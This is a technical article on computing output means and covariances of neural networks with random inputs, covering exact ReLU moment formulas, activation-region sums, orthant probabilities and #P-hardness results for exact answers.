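# Output Statistics of Nonlinear Stochastic Neural Networks: Why Exact Answers Are Hard, the Fokker–Planck Equation, and the Approximations in Use

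## Random inputs, nonlinear units and what is to be computed

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. In most networks the units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Given the weights, the biases and an input, the output can be calculated directly.

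Often nobody knows a network's input exactly. Sensor readings have measurement error, images have pixel noise, and neurons in the brain receive fluctuating currents. A probability distribution over inputs produces a probability distribution over outputs, and people usually want to know its centre and spread first. The *output statistics* of a network are the mean vector and the covariance matrix of its output, for fixed weights and a random input or random internal noise. If every unit is linear, two short matrix formulas give both, but these formulas do not hold for nonlinear units.

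People want output statistics for different reasons. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, consider vehicles, industrial robots and medicine, where users need to know how likely a network is to fail as well as how accurate it usually is. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, worry about failures so rare that a training run may never draw one. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain layered network.) Neuroscientists want to explain the spread itself, because the same stimulus produces a different neural response on each trial. Hennequin and Lengyel (2016), in *Characterizing variability in nonlinear, recurrent neuronal networks*, set out to compute that variability from the wiring of the circuit.

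### Means, covariances and the linear part of a layer

Write the input as a vector x of n numbers. A layer first forms the weighted sums

y = Wx + b,

where row i of the matrix W holds the weights of unit i and b holds the biases. It then applies a function h to each entry of y separately. Mathematicians call the map Wx + b affine, meaning linear plus a shift. A very common h is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(y, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Another is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

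With E for the average over the distribution of x, the mean vector μ and covariance matrix C have the entries

μᵢ = E[xᵢ],  Cᵢⱼ = E[(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ)].

The diagonal entries of C are the variances of the components, the average squared distances from their means. An off-diagonal entry is positive if two components tend to be above or below their means together, and negative if one tends to be above its mean when the other is below.

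Keeping only the n variances avoids computing roughly n²/2 covariances, but it can badly underestimate the output variance. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives a small example in which one random number of variance 1 is copied into m hidden units and the output is the average of the copies. The output equals the original number, so its variance is 1. Keeping only the variances and treating the copies as independent gives 1/m, which is too small by a factor of m.

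For an affine map y = Wx + b, the output mean and covariance follow exactly from the mean μ and covariance C of the input x. Averaging is linear, so the mean of y is Wμ + b. Subtracting this mean from y leaves W(x − μ), and averaging the product of that vector and its transpose gives the covariance W C Wᵀ. For example, if two inputs each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, two units that compute their sum and difference have variances of 3 and 1 and a covariance of 0. Ignoring the covariance between the inputs would give the sum a variance of 2.

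That derivation holds for any distribution of x that has a mean and a covariance. In a network without nonlinear functions, repeating the step layer by layer gives the mean and covariance of the output.

### The Gaussian, and what lies beyond the covariance

Most work on the problem starts from a Gaussian, or normal, input. In one dimension its density is

p(x) = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)),

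with mean μ and variance σ²; the standard normal has μ = 0 and σ = 1. In any number of dimensions the mean vector and the covariance matrix fix a Gaussian completely, and an affine map turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian. For a linear network with Gaussian input, then, the output statistics contain everything there is to know about the output.

For other distributions the list goes on. Cumulants are a sequence of statistics that starts with the mean (order one) and the covariance (order two). For a single variable the third is E[(x − μ)³], which measures lopsidedness, and the fourth is E[(x − μ)⁴] − 3σ⁴, which is positive for heavy tails. The general definition works through products. To get the average of a product of k variables, take every way of splitting the k variables into groups, multiply the cumulants of the groups, and add up the results. For two variables this gives

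E[xᵢxⱼ] = κ(xᵢ)κ(xⱼ) + κ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

which is just the usual relation between the average product, the means and the covariance. Affine maps handle the higher orders as easily as the first two, at least on paper: the third-order cumulants of y follow from those of x and three copies of W.

All cumulants of a Gaussian from order three upward are zero, so Wu and colleagues use the higher cumulants to measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Probabilistic computation and uncertainty quantification with emerging covariance* that a distribution has either no non-zero cumulants beyond the second or infinitely many. Keeping a non-zero third cumulant and setting all higher ones to zero may therefore be useful, but no probability distribution has exactly those cumulants.

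### One ReLU

Now put a standard normal x through a single ReLU and call the result z. The negative half of the distribution contributes nothing, so with φ for the standard normal density

E[z] = ∫₀^∞ x φ(x) dx = φ(0) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.3989.

The integral is easy because x φ(x) is minus the derivative of φ. By symmetry the average of z² is half the average of x², which is 1/2. Hence

Var z = 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.3408.

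When the mean input is 0, applying the ReLU to it gives ReLU(0) = 0. This is not the mean output, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so they no longer cancel the positive ones in the average. No function of the input mean alone can correct this. If x is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the output mean is 0.3989σ, so inputs with the same mean can give any positive output mean.

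In general, the mean of a nonlinear function depends on the whole distribution of its input, not only on the input's mean and variance. Let x be +1 or −1 with equal chance. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, just like the standard normal, but now z is 1 or 0 with equal chance, with mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The cumulants of the two inputs agree up to order three, but the fourth is −2 for x and 0 for the Gaussian.

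The output of the ReLU is also no longer Gaussian. It is exactly zero with probability one half, and its third cumulant is about 0.3265. The calculation for a second layer would have to start from this non-Gaussian distribution.

### Two kinds of network

A *static network* is a chain of such layers that maps one random input vector to one output, with no time in the model:

f(x) = W₍L+1₎ h(W₍L₎ ⋯ h(W₍1₎x + b₍1₎) ⋯ + b₍L₎) + b₍L+1₎.

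Kuang and Lin state the full problem as characterising the distribution of f(x) for a Gaussian input x and a fixed function f. The output mean is the integral of f(x)p(x) over the input space, where p is the density of x, and the covariance is a similar integral. The input space has one dimension per input component, and Wu and colleagues work with up to 256 components. At that size, a grid with ten points along each axis would need 10²⁵⁶ runs of the network.

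A *noisy dynamical network* has a state x that changes continuously in time, under its own dynamics and under random noise:

dx = (−x + W h(x) + b) dt + G dB.

The term −x makes each unit decay towards zero when it gets no input. The term W h(x) carries signals between units, and since W can connect any unit to any other, the signals may travel in loops. In Hennequin and Lengyel's version, x holds the neurons' membrane potentials and h(x) their firing rates, and each neuron has its own time constant. Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba (2026), in *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks*, call this a standard model of the field. If h is linear, the model becomes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a noisy system with linear drift and constant noise.

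In the last term, B(t) is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with ever smaller and more frequent steps. Its change over any time interval of length s is Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance s, and is independent of everything that happened before. The typical size of the change is therefore √s, which is much larger than s when s is small. Over an interval of 0.01 the typical change is 0.1, a rate of 10, and over an interval of 0.0001 the rate is 100. The rate grows without limit as the interval shrinks, so Brownian motion has no derivative in the ordinary sense. Physicists write one down anyway and call it white noise, a signal whose values at any two different times are uncorrelated.

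One can avoid the missing derivative by reading the equation as a recipe for a small time step ε:

x(t + ε) = x(t) + ε(−x(t) + W h(x(t)) + b) + √ε G ζ,

where ζ is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers at each step. Hennequin and Lengyel derive most of their theory from this form, and a computer can run it directly. The bracket is the *drift*, the average rate of change of the state. The *diffusion*, GGᵀ, gives the strength and correlation of the noise: over a short time ε the noise adds a covariance of εGGᵀ to the state.

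White noise is an idealisation because real neural and synaptic fluctuations last for a finite time. Mato and colleagues therefore use noise with an adjustable correlation time. They recover white noise by letting that time go to zero while keeping the integrated strength of the noise constant.

For this network the output statistics are the mean and covariance of x(t), or of the rates h(x(t)), over all possible courses of the noise. An experimenter would call that averaging over trials. In many networks the distribution of x eventually stops changing, and its mean and covariance in that *stationary distribution* are then the natural targets. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how the whole density of x evolves, but the difficulty already appears in the mean. Averaging the network equation gives

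dμ/dt = −μ + W E[h(x)] + b,

and E[h(x)] is the mean of a nonlinear function again, the quantity that could not be had from the mean input in the ReLU calculation.

### Fixed weights and random weights

Much of the theory of neural networks instead fixes the input and averages over random weights, as they are before training. In *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, all weights are independent standard Gaussians, and as the layers get wider the network approaches a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

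Averaging over inputs and averaging over weights give different results, even for a network with one weight and output w·ReLU(x). With w fixed and x standard normal, the mean is 0.3989w and the variance is 0.3408w². With x fixed and w standard normal, the mean is 0 and the variance is ReLU(x)². For a particular network with w = 2, the mean output over inputs is 0.798, which cannot be found by averaging over w. Wu and colleagues use the physics terms "quenched" for an average over inputs with the weights fixed and "annealed" for an average over the weights.

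The fixed-weight problem can still involve random weights. Wu and colleagues draw weights at random to generate test networks, but they give their algorithm each network's actual weights and average its squared error over networks only afterwards. Mato and colleagues draw the couplings W at random once and keep them fixed, while the noise varies over time. Their large-network theory averages over both the couplings and the noise.

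Weights are also uncertain in practice, because limited training data does not determine them exactly. Venturi, in *Deep learning with stochastic neural networks*, treats networks with added noise and networks with random weights as separate models. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) combines input and weight uncertainty using a first-order approximation of the network. The resulting output covariance has one term for the input, one for the weights, and cross terms for any correlation between them. With fixed weights, only the input term remains.

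### What counts as an exact answer

In the strictest sense, an exact answer is a closed formula, such as 1/√(2π) for the mean of the ReLU. The definition of a closed formula is a matter of convention. *What is a closed-form number?* admits only numbers that can be built from rational numbers in finitely many steps using arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule to grade answers to unsolved problems. It also accepts standard special functions, but not unevaluated integrals, limits or infinite series.

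When the Gaussian input of a ReLU has a nonzero mean, the output mean involves Φ, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Φ is a special function rather than an elementary one. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, count two-dimensional Gaussian integrals as closed form too, and on that basis call their formulas for one hidden layer exact, in contrast to earlier infinite series. Wright and colleagues, who derived such a series, also call it exact because one can compute it to any precision.

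An algorithm can be exact without a formula. If each of n inputs is 0 or 1 with equal chance, running the network on all 2ⁿ possible inputs and averaging the outputs gives the true mean. For n = 20 this takes about a million runs, which is easily done. For n = 100 it takes about 10³⁰, so the method is exact only in principle. How an exact algorithm's running time grows with the size of the network therefore matters more than whether such an algorithm exists.

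For most purposes, an estimate within any error the user chooses would be enough, with the amount of computation depending on that error. Numerical integration provides this with little computation in one or two dimensions. Monte Carlo sampling, which averages over random runs of the network, works in any number of dimensions, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and its error falls only as one over the square root of the number of runs.

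The word "exact" in the title of Kuang and Lin refers to single layers. Their formulas give the true mean and covariance of a layer's output when its input is Gaussian, so the result is exact for a network with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the method also treats the input to each later layer as Gaussian, which it generally is not after a ReLU. Kuang and Lin construct a network with two nonlinear layers on which the method's answer is arbitrarily wrong.

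## Exact formulas for one layer and why they fail at the second

The integral for a single ReLU was easy partly because its input had mean zero. In a trained network, the weighted sum u that enters a unit can have any mean μ and any standard deviation σ. It is still Gaussian as long as the network's input is, and the integral is hardly more difficult. Write u = μ + σt with t standard normal. The unit is active, meaning that its output z = ReLU(u) is positive, when t > −μ/σ. Hence

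E[z] = ∫₋μ/σ^∞ (μ + σt) φ(t) dt = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ).

The same integral with the square inside gives

E[z²] = (μ² + σ²) Φ(μ/σ) + μσ φ(μ/σ),

and the variance is E[z²] − E[z]². If μ is many standard deviations above zero, Φ is nearly 1 and φ nearly 0, so the unit passes on the mean μ and the variance σ² like a linear unit. If μ is far below zero, both output statistics vanish. For μ = −1 and σ = 1 the mean is 0.0833 and the variance 0.0684.

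Frey and Hinton (1998) give these formulas in an appendix to *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, published in *Neural Computation* in 1999. They needed each unit's output mean and variance to train networks with Gaussian noise at every unit. Wu and colleagues trace the analytic work on uncertain inputs at least as far back as this paper. The appendix also covers the S-shaped function Φ(u). Its mean is Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), but Frey and Hinton found no closed form for its variance and used a bound instead.

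### Two correlated units

A layer's output also has covariances, and these require the average of the product zᵢzⱼ. Thompson and McCrory derived it for two ReLUs whose inputs have any means and variances and a correlation ρ strictly between −1 and 1. Write Φ₂(a, b; ρ) for the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below a and b respectively, and φ₂ for their joint density. With αᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ and ωᵢⱼ = (αᵢ − ραⱼ)/√(1 − ρ²),

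E[zᵢzⱼ] = (μᵢμⱼ + ρσᵢσⱼ) Φ₂(αᵢ, αⱼ; ρ) + μⱼσᵢ φ(αᵢ) Φ(ωⱼᵢ) + μᵢσⱼ φ(αⱼ) Φ(ωᵢⱼ) + σᵢσⱼ(1 − ρ²) φ₂(αᵢ, αⱼ; ρ).

The product is zero unless both units are active, and Φ₂(αᵢ, αⱼ; ρ) is the probability that they are. Thompson and McCrory took a known formula for the average product of two Gaussian variables, given that both exceed zero, and multiplied it by that probability. If ρ = 0, the expression factors into E[zᵢ]E[zⱼ], as it should for independent units.

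Φ₂ is a two-dimensional integral with no elementary formula, though statistical software computes it routinely. When both means are zero, geometry gives the answer. As *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* (2011) explains, a change of coordinates that makes the two variables independent turns the quadrant where both are positive into a wedge. The probability is then the angle of the wedge divided by the full circle. For ρ = 0.5 the angle is 120 degrees, so both units are active a third of the time, against a quarter for independent inputs. For unit variances the covariance becomes

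Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ) − 1] / (2π).

At ρ = 0.5 the covariance is 0.1453. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) also gives a series for it, 0.2500ρ + 0.0796ρ² + 0.0066ρ⁴ + …, whose first three terms match the exact value at ρ = 0.5 to four decimals. The function is not symmetric in ρ. At ρ = −0.5 the covariance is −0.1047, and at ρ = −1, where one unit receives x and the other −x, it is only −0.1592, although each output has variance 0.3408.

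### A trained network with one hidden layer

These formulas are enough for a network with one hidden layer. They give the mean vector γ and covariance matrix Γ of the hidden outputs z. If the network's output is βᵀz + d, its mean is βᵀγ + d and its variance is βᵀΓβ, by the rule for affine maps.

Thompson and McCrory checked this on the problem of estimating the state of health of lithium-ion cells from their electrical impedance. They reduced each measurement to two numbers, modelled the uncertainty in those numbers as Gaussian, and trained networks with 12 hidden units on 124 samples. For each of 40 test points, they computed the output mean and variance from the formulas and by Monte Carlo sampling. With a thousand samples per point, the root-mean-square gap between the two methods was 0.0022 for the mean and 0.00031 for the variance. With a million samples, the gaps were 0.000068 and 0.00001.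 They shrank almost exactly as one over the square root of the number of samples, as expected if they came from sampling error alone. The samples came from the same Gaussian that the formulas assume, so the test confirms the algebra but not the Gaussian model of the measurement errors.

The variance of the output requires a two-dimensional integral for each pair of hidden units. Twelve units form 66 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, which a computer can manage. The variance never involves three units jointly, however wide the layer is, because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units and squaring it gives products of at most two units.

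### What enters the second layer

Suppose the weighted sum s of the first layer's outputs goes into another ReLU. The formulas above still give the exact mean and variance of s. But the mean of ReLU(s) depends on how much of the distribution of s lies above zero and how far above. Because s is not Gaussian, its mean and variance are not enough to determine the mean of ReLU(s).

Each hidden unit contributes a spike of probability at exactly zero and a cut-off Gaussian tail, a density that Ghahramani and Hinton drew in 1997 for models built from such units. Adding several units mixes these spikes and tails. Take two independent standard normal inputs and let s be the sum of the two ReLU outputs:

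- With probability 1/4 both units are off, and s is exactly 0.
- With probability 1/2 exactly one unit is on, and s follows the positive half of a normal distribution.
- With probability 1/4 both are on, and s has the density (2/√π) e^(−s²/4) erf(s/2), where erf is the error function, a rescaled Φ.

With n units, the distribution of s is a mixture of up to 2ⁿ of these cases. The sum in the second layer is a single number, but its distribution depends on which of the n units are on together. A ReLU of a sum does not split into terms for pairs of units, so the shortcut that worked for the output variance does not apply here.

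In the running ReLU example, y = ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1) with x standard normal, the first layer sends s = |x| − 1 to the second. The one-layer formulas correctly give s a mean of −0.2021 and a variance of 0.3634, but these don't determine the mean after the second ReLU. A variable that is −0.2021 plus or minus 0.6028 with equal chance has the same mean and variance, but its mean after the ReLU is 0.2003, while the true value for the network is 0.1666. Thompson and McCrory call the extension to more layers more challenging because it would require the full joint distribution after the second affine map. The Gaussian approximation of Kuang and Lin avoids this requirement but is no longer exact.

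### A ReLU network, piece by piece

Exact moments for deeper networks do exist, because a ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. If one knows which units are active, no nonlinearity is left. An *activation pattern* is a list with one entry per hidden unit, 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. For a given pattern, each layer's ReLUs amount to multiplication by a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros. A network with two hidden layers then computes

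f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

which is affine in x.

The inputs that produce one pattern form an *activation region*. Each unit adds one linear inequality, which requires its weighted sum to be positive or requires it not to be, so the region is a convex set with flat sides. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives the example of a network with inputs x and y and two hidden layers of three units each, which computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). The pattern with the first two units of each layer active and the third inactive occurs exactly where x > 0 and y > x, and the output there is −x. Only seven of the 64 combinations of active and inactive units occur, and two of those occur only on sets with no area, such as a line. Researchers count regions in at least six different ways, which give totals from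 three to seven for this network. For a Gaussian input with an invertible covariance, the choice hardly matters, since sets with no area have probability zero.

Number the remaining regions r = 1, 2, … and write the network on region r as Aᵣx + cᵣ. Let pᵣ be the probability that x falls in the region, mᵣ the mean of x given that it does, and Sᵣ the mean of xxᵀ given that it does. Averaging region by region gives

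E[f] = Σᵣ pᵣ (Aᵣmᵣ + cᵣ),

E[ffᵀ] = Σᵣ pᵣ (AᵣSᵣAᵣᵀ + Aᵣmᵣcᵣᵀ + cᵣmᵣᵀAᵣᵀ + cᵣcᵣᵀ).

These sums are exact at any depth. The same decomposition describes the whole output distribution, which *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (Chaudhari and Moura, 2025) calls a mixture of truncated Gaussians, meaning Gaussians restricted to part of the space. This description fits when the affine map on each region is one-to-one. Otherwise, the pieces can have other shapes, like the density with erf above.

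### Orthant probabilities

It remains to find pᵣ, mᵣ and Sᵣ. Chaudhari and Moura turn pᵣ into a standard problem. They compute the weighted sums of all hidden units with the pattern's affine maps and stack them into one vector. This vector is an affine function of x and therefore Gaussian. The input lies in the region exactly when every entry of the vector has the sign that the pattern prescribes. The set of vectors with prescribed signs is called an *orthant* (a quadrant in two dimensions, an octant in three), so pᵣ is the probability that a Gaussian vector falls in an orthant, known as an *orthant probability*.

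If the entries are independent, the orthant probability is a product of values of Φ. Otherwise the difficulty depends on the dimension, which here is the number of hidden units in the whole network. (With more hidden units than inputs, the covariance matrix is singular and one has to transform the integral first.) *Computation of Gaussian orthant probabilities in high dimension* (Ridgway, 2014) surveys the methods for computing it. Good numerical routines exist in three dimensions. Above that, one can split the orthant into simpler sets, but the work grows factorially with the dimension, and 10! is about 3.6 million. Beyond about ten dimensions, people use Monte Carlo methods. Ridgway also showed that for one family of covariance matrices, the relative variance of the most common such method grows exponentially with the dimension. So every term in an "exact" sum over regions may have sampling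 error.

Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, get around this by using input densities made of polynomial pieces on a bounded box. They cut each region into simplices, the higher-dimensional version of triangles, and integrate the polynomials over these exactly. A Gaussian restricted to a box lies between two piecewise polynomials, which give guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the output's distribution function. On a ReLU network with layers of 32, 16 and 8 units and noise on one input, the bounds were 0.013 apart on average. Estimates from 100 million random samples fell outside the bounds at about 7 of 20 checkpoints, which Kofnov and colleagues attribute partly to places where the distribution function is flat and the bounds are extremely tight. None of their experiments has more than three random inputs,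 and they leave larger networks to future work.

### How many regions there are

The sums also require a list of the regions. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) describes the brute-force method of trying every on/off assignment of the hidden units. With N hidden units there are 2ᴺ assignments, each with its own set of inequalities to check. Most assignments are usually impossible, so a better algorithm moves from region to region. Balestriero, Paris and Baraniuk (2020), in *Analytical Probability Distributions and EM-Learning for Deep Generative Networks*, start from the region of one sampled input, cross each of its faces into the neighbouring regions, and repeat until they find no new regions. The amount of computation then grows with the number of regions that exist.

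In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each unit draws one straight line across the plane, and n lines cut the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. Twelve units, as in the battery network, give at most 79 regions, far fewer than the 4,096 assignments. Adding layers can produce many more regions, because a unit in a later layer can bend at a different place in each region made by the earlier layers. A 2014 construction by Montúfar and colleagues, restated in *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025), gives networks whose number of regions grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. With two inputs and ten units per layer, each hidden layer multiplies the number by 25, so two layers give 625 regions and five give almost ten million. Doubling the width to 20 units raises the two-layer number to 10,000, while doubling the depth to four layers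 raises it to 390,625. The number of inputs also appears in the exponent.

These are worst cases, and Chaudhari and Moura note that trained networks usually have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum. But a Gaussian input with an invertible covariance gives every region with nonzero volume some probability, so an exact answer must include them all. Chaudhari and Moura enumerated all patterns only for a network with three hidden layers of four units, which has at most 4,096 patterns. For that network, the distributions they computed agreed closely with a million Monte Carlo runs.

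For a classifier of handwritten digits with three layers of 16 units, they searched only for the likely patterns. The search fixes a unit as on or off when its probability of being active is far enough from one half, and tries both states for the others. The strictest setting fixed every unit with a probability above 0.6 or below 0.4, and the resulting list contained the patterns of 1% to 16% of test images, depending on the digit. The loosest setting fixed only units above 0.9 or below 0.1, and its list contained the patterns of 63% to 100%. Moments computed from such a list omit the contribution of the missing regions.

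Stargalla and colleagues proved that even counting the regions of a network with one hidden layer is #P-hard. But the pairwise formulas are enough to compute the mean and variance of such a network's output, so a large number of regions does not by itself make the moments hard to compute.

### The ReLU example in full

The ReLU example is small enough to carry out the sum by hand. ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, because one of the two terms is always zero and the other is the size of x. The network therefore computes y = ReLU(|x| − 1). Its three ReLUs allow eight patterns. Apart from the single point x = 0, where all three are off, four occur:

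| Input | Active units | Output y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < −1 | ReLU(−x) and the second-layer unit | −x − 1 | 0.1587 |
| −1 ≤ x < 0 | ReLU(−x) | 0 | 0.3413 |
| 0 < x ≤ 1 | ReLU(x) | 0 | 0.3413 |
| x > 1 | ReLU(x) and the second-layer unit | x − 1 | 0.1587 |

Write Q(1) = 1 − Φ(1) = 0.1587 for the upper tail of the normal distribution; φ(1) is 0.2420. The two middle regions contribute nothing, and the two outer ones contribute equally by symmetry. For x > 1, the average of x over the region, multiplied by the region's probability, is ∫₁^∞ xφ(x) dx = φ(1). The mean of the output is therefore

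E[y] = 2[φ(1) − Q(1)] = 0.1666.

For the second moment, integration by parts gives ∫₁^∞ x²φ(x) dx = φ(1) + Q(1). Expanding (x − 1)² = x² − 2x + 1 and integrating term by term yields

E[y²] = 2[φ(1) + Q(1) − 2φ(1) + Q(1)] = 2[2Q(1) − φ(1)] = 0.1507,

and the variance is 0.1507 − 0.1666² = 0.1229. The output is exactly zero with probability 0.6827.

A shorter route uses the identity ReLU(|x| − 1) = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1), whose right-hand side is a network with one hidden layer. Each of its two units has a Gaussian input with mean −1 and variance 1, so each has the mean 0.0833 and variance 0.0684 computed at the start of this section. The two units are never active together, so their covariance is −0.0833² = −0.0069. Adding the means gives 0.1666 again, and adding the variances and twice the covariance gives 0.1229 again.

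This shortcut works for every ReLU network with a single input, because the graph of such a network is a chain of straight segments, which can always be written as a straight line plus one ReLU for each bend. The regions are intervals, so pᵣ, mᵣ and Sᵣ follow from φ and Φ at the endpoints, without orthant probabilities. The number of intervals can still become large. Each unit can switch at most once on an interval where its input is affine, so a layer of n units splits every interval into at most n + 1 parts. Twenty layers of two units could in principle produce 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, intervals.

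With two inputs, the shortcut fails in general. A network with one hidden layer can bend only along full straight lines, one for each unit. The function max(−y, min(0, −x)) bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin, so no network with one hidden layer of any width can compute it.

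## The computational complexity of exact answers

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no fast method computes exact moments in general. A long sum over activation regions does not prove this, because another formula might avoid the sum for deeper networks or other inputs, as the pairwise formulas do for one hidden layer with Gaussian input.

### Counting problems

The numbers 1, 5 and 6 can be split into two groups with equal sums, since 6 = 1 + 5. The numbers 2, 3 and 7 also add up to 12 but cannot be split this way. Checking a proposed split takes a few additions, but finding one can take far longer because n numbers have 2ⁿ subsets.

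The class NP consists of yes/no questions, such as "is there an equal split?", for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of the matching counting problems, such as "how many subsets sum to exactly half of the total?" For the numbers 1, 5 and 6, the answer is 2, counting the subsets {6} and {1, 5}. For 2, 3 and 7, the answer is 0.

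A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P. Counting equal splits is #P-hard. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any #P-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none. A fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem would also let us solve every problem in NP quickly, because anyone who knows the number of solutions knows whether there are any.

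### One logistic unit with binary inputs

A logistic unit computes F(x) = g(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), where g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Let each input be 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the others. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proves that computing the mean of F is #P-hard. It also proves that, for independent inputs, computing SHAP scores, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs, is exactly as hard as computing the model's mean output.

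Their proof turns any list of numbers k₁, …, kₙ into a logistic unit whose mean output reveals the number of equal splits. Let the total of the numbers be 2c, and choose the weights

wᵢ = m kᵢ,  w₀ = −mc − m/2,

with m a large constant. Each input vector picks out the subset of numbers with xᵢ = 1. If these add up to s, the unit receives m(s − c) − m/2, so its output is close to 0 for s ≤ c and close to 1 for s ≥ c + 1.

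Now pair each subset with its complement, whose sum is 2c − s. If s differs from c, exactly one of the two sums is above c, and the two outputs add up to about 1. If s equals c, both outputs are close to 0. For the numbers 1, 5 and 6, with m = 12:

| Subset and complement | Sums | Outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } and {1, 5, 6} | 0 and 12 | 0.0000 and 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| {1} and {5, 6} | 1 and 11 | 0.0000 and 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
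| {5} and {1, 6} | 5 and 7 | 0.0000 and 0.9975 | 0.9975 |
| {6} and {1, 5} | 6 and 6 | 0.0025 and 0.0025 | 0.0049 |

The mean over all eight inputs is 0.3753. If N subsets contain exactly half of the total, the mean is approximately (2ⁿ − N)/2ⁿ⁺¹, and therefore

N ≈ 2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ E[F].

In this example, the estimate of N is 8 − 16 × 0.3753 = 1.995, which rounds to the correct answer, 2. For the numbers 2, 3 and 7, the mean is 0.4997 and the estimate rounds to 0. The rounding always works if m is at least about 1.4(n + 4), so the weights have only slightly more digits than the original numbers. A fast algorithm for the mean would therefore give a fast way to count equal splits, and so to count the solutions of every problem in #P. Since a single logistic unit is the smallest sigmoid network, the theorem covers sigmoid networks of every size.

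ReLUs are no easier. For whole numbers s, the expression

ReLU(s − c + 1) − 2 ReLU(s − c) + ReLU(s − c − 1)

is 1 if s = c and 0 otherwise. A network with these three hidden units and random binary inputs has a mean output of exactly N/2ⁿ.

### Why Gaussian inputs help, and when they stop helping

If the inputs are Gaussian, their weighted sum is also Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean output of the logistic unit is then ∫ g(μ + σt) φ(t) dt, a one-dimensional integral regardless of the number of inputs.

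This integral depends on the weights only through μ and σ. The weights 1, 5, 6 and the weights 2, 3, 7 have the same sum, 12, and the same sum of squares, 62, so units with these weights have the same mean output, 0.4495, when their inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 1/2 and variance 1/4. With binary inputs of the same mean and variance, the mean outputs are 0.3753 and 0.4997, because they depend on where each of the 2ⁿ subset sums of the weights lies relative to the threshold.

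The difficulty also depends on how many different sums the weighted inputs can produce. With 100 binary inputs and whole-number weights from 0 to 1,000, there are at most 100,001. A table of the probability of each sum, updated one input at a time, gives the exact mean in about ten million steps. The problem is hard only when the weights have many digits, so that few subsets of the inputs share a sum.

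For ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs, the mean output is easy to compute with one hidden layer, but computing it to about n binary digits is #P-hard with two. The hardness returns because the first layer can turn Gaussian inputs into random bits. The function ReLU(Kx) − ReLU(Kx − 1) is 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x ≥ 1/K, with a steep ramp in between. If K = n·2ⁿ, the probability that at least one of n standard normal inputs lands on its ramp is below 0.4/2ⁿ. Suppose the first layer applies this function to every input and the second contains the three counting ReLUs. The output always lies between 0 and 1, so its mean is within 0.4/2ⁿ of N/2ⁿ, and multiplying the mean by 2ⁿ and rounding gives N.

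The problem can stay hard even when a network has few inputs and narrow layers. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies deep ReLU networks with a single input and layers of three units. The input encodes n yes/no choices as one number between 0 and 1, written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. For n = 2 the possible inputs are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. The network reads off one digit after another. The gap between the digits is necessary because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, which cannot jump between values at a single point. Counting how many of the 2ⁿ inputs give an output of zero is #P-complete, meaning #P-hard and itself in #P. Whether this result extends from the encoded points to all real inputs is open.

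### Counting unsafe inputs

People who test networks for safety often want the probability that the output falls in a forbidden set. This probability is also a mean, of a function that is 1 for forbidden outputs and 0 for all others. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, studied it by counting the points in a finite grid of inputs that violate a given safety property. Dividing this count by the number of grid points gives the *violation rate*, the probability of a violation for an input drawn uniformly from the grid.

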